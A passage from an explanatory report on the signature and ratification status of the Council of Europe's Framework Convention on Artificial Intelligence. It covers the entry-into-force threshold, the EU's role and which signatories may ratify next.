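| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU (ratified 15 May 2026), Israel, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | |
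| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina (ratified 28 October 2026) | |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | |

The Council of Europe (2026) also counted 21 signatories when it announced Albania's signature. Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification came a few days too late for the Dutch list of October 2026, but it appears in the Council of Europe Treaty Office's monthly record, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list contains nothing new about the Convention.

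Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 19 members outside the EU have signed the convention; Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Five of the 11 participating non-members have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory. It signed less than four months after Finke, the German negotiator, told a EuroDIG audience that he hoped for signatures from the region.

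### Mistaken reports

Some published accounts greatly overstate the Convention's progress. An August 2025 update to Jeremy Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, said that the treaty had received enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but none of the three had done so, and France had not signed. The first ratification came nine months after the update.

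The wiki article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives another inflated figure, saying that more than 50 countries, including the EU's member states, have endorsed the treaty. Twenty states have signed, and the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, which brings the total to 47. The higher figure may come from the negotiations, in which 57 states took part, but taking part did not commit them to sign.

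### How the threshold works

Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify the Convention, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Three months must then pass, and the Convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) contains the full treaty text.

If Norway and Moldova ratified in January 2027 and Japan followed on 10 March, Japan's would be the fifth ratification. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Norway and Moldova would be the three required member states. The three-month period would end on 10 June, and the Convention would enter into force on 1 July 2027. It would bind only those four states and the EU.

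If Canada, Japan and Uruguay ratified instead, the Convention would have its five ratifications but only one from a member state. The three months would not start until two more members had ratified.

Even if three suitable ratifications arrived in December 2026, the Convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027. Supervision would start later. If the Convention took effect on 1 July 2027, the Conference of the Parties would have until mid-2028 to agree on its rules of procedure. The first parties would have until mid-2029 to submit their first reports, almost five years after the signing ceremony in Vilnius.

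### Why the EU counts towards five but not three

The EU counts towards the five because it is a signatory, but not towards the three, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe.

All 27 EU countries are members of the Council of Europe, but EU law is an obstacle to their ratifying the Convention. The Convention itself allows them to ratify, and Article 27 even contains a rule for "Parties which are members of the European Union".

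In June 2024, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) stated that "only the Union should become a party" to the Convention. This would make it an "EU only" agreement rather than a "mixed" one, which member states join alongside the EU. Under the EU's treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. According to the EU's court, an agreement can do this if EU law already covers most of the same area. The Commission considered that the AI Act already covered most of the Convention's area. The Act applies to public and private actors, as the Convention can, and has similar exclusions for national security, defence and research.

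The Council of the European Union, which is made up of the EU's national governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, approved the signing in August 2024 through its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). It later approved the ratification through *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026 on the conclusion* (2026). Under the second decision, the EU is to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

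This fits the Commission's view, although a rule about implementation does not by itself determine who may ratify. Better evidence is that none of the 27 member states has signed in more than two years, as Finke predicted.

The European Commission has also planned on the EU acting for all of them. In its *Statement by the Commission* (2024), it undertook to seek 27 votes for the EU in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it failed, it would consider "other appropriate courses of action", which could conceivably include letting the member states join in their own right. But a dispute over votes would come only after entry into force, so it can't help the Convention reach the threshold.

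The three member-state ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 members. The EU's approach avoided the need for approval in 27 national parliaments, but it also means that more than half of the Council of Europe's members can't count toward the three. Some EU countries might have taken many years to ratify a mixed agreement, but any three of them would have met the requirement. Once the Convention is in force, it will still bind the 27 through EU law, rather than as parties.

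The EU ratified the treaty 20 months after signing it. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. After the national governments' decision in April, the EU ratified on 15 May during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The Parliament's vote shows broad support within the EU, but the states whose ratifications are still missing are outside it.

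### The member states that could ratify next

Bosnia and Herzegovina shows that a small state can move quickly. According to the government's press release *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025), ministers approved the signing in 2025 and gave instructions for ratification at the same time. The country signed that December and ratified less than 11 months later. It ratified two other Council of Europe treaties the same day, on trafficking in human organs and on the protection of lawyers, so it may have been clearing a backlog more than prioritizing AI.

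Fourteen other member states have signed, and any three of them could bring the Convention into force by ratifying it. Like Bosnia and Herzegovina, six of them are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Candidates must align their laws with the EU's, now including the AI Act, so the Convention should require little more of them. This gives them a reason to ratify, although a weaker one for Georgia, whose government has suspended its membership talks.

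Ukraine has at least done some of the preparation. When it signed, it made its declaration on private companies and another excluding territory under Russian occupation. But it has had more urgent treaties to deal with. In May 2026 it ratified a newer Council of Europe convention, which sets up an international commission to handle claims for war damage in Ukraine. Ireland, Latvia and the EU ratified it the same month, and Moldova followed in October, so that convention gained five ratifications in under five months. Governments can ratify quickly when a subject is urgent enough for them, so the Council of Europe's procedures are not what is holding up the AI treaty.

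Norway has already declared how it will treat private companies, a choice that other governments may still have to make. Like Iceland and Liechtenstein, it also adopts much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area. All three should find it fairly easy to comply, yet Norway and Iceland signed on the first day and had still not ratified more than two years later.

Switzerland has made a clearer commitment, but its procedure is longer. In February 2025 its government announced that it would ratify the Convention and asked for a draft of the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. The draft must then go through public consultation and parliament, and voters may be able to demand a referendum. Switzerland will therefore probably not be among the first five parties.

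The United Kingdom could ratify faster. Its government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may then ratify unless Parliament objects. It would need new legislation only where existing law did not meet the Convention's requirements. Since Britain was among the states that wanted flexible rules on private companies, it should not need a general AI law first. Its delay may therefore reflect political priorities more than legal obstacles.

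### Japan, Canada and the United States

Ratifications by Japan and Canada would count toward the five the Convention needs to enter into force, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that relies mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation. It could present this law as part of the "other appropriate measures" that the Convention allows for the private sector. Canada has less to cite because its proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, a month before Canada signed the Convention. It could still ratify and rely on administrative measures.

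The United States is the least likely of the large signatories to ratify. It signed under President Biden, but President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Ratification would normally require approval by two-thirds of the Senate, so even a more sympathetic president would need support from both parties. Hoxtell's view that ratification is highly unlikely under Trump still seems right. The American signature remained on the Dutch list in October 2026. The Convention can enter into force without the United States.

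The convention can enter into force without any party from outside Europe. The EU, Bosnia and Herzegovina and three more European states would be enough, which is realistic given who has signed. Entry into force in 2027 or 2028 looks more likely than not, since the two existing ratifications came within six months of each other and there are a fair number of likely candidates. But none of the remaining signatories appears to have set a date for ratifying.

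### The precedent of Convention 108+

Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, is a reason for caution. It is the 1981 convention as amended by a protocol that opened for signature in October 2018. The protocol was to take effect once every party to the old convention had ratified it or, after five years, once 38 had done so. By mid-2025, fewer than 38 had ratified it.

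Moldova ratified the protocol on 15 May 2026, more than seven years after it opened for signature, according to the Council of Europe. The EU ratified the AI convention in Moldova's capital the same day. Moldova, which had signed the convention in Vilnius, did not ratify it that day.

The data protection protocol's long wait does not mean that the AI convention will take as long, because the AI convention needs far fewer ratifications. If the protocol had needed only five, it could have taken effect within about three years of opening, since more than five states had ratified it by the end of 2020. The AI convention had only two ratifications after a similar period. This is partly because EU countries, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Lithuania, were among the first to ratify the protocol, whereas the AI convention has to reach its threshold without separate ratifications from EU countries.
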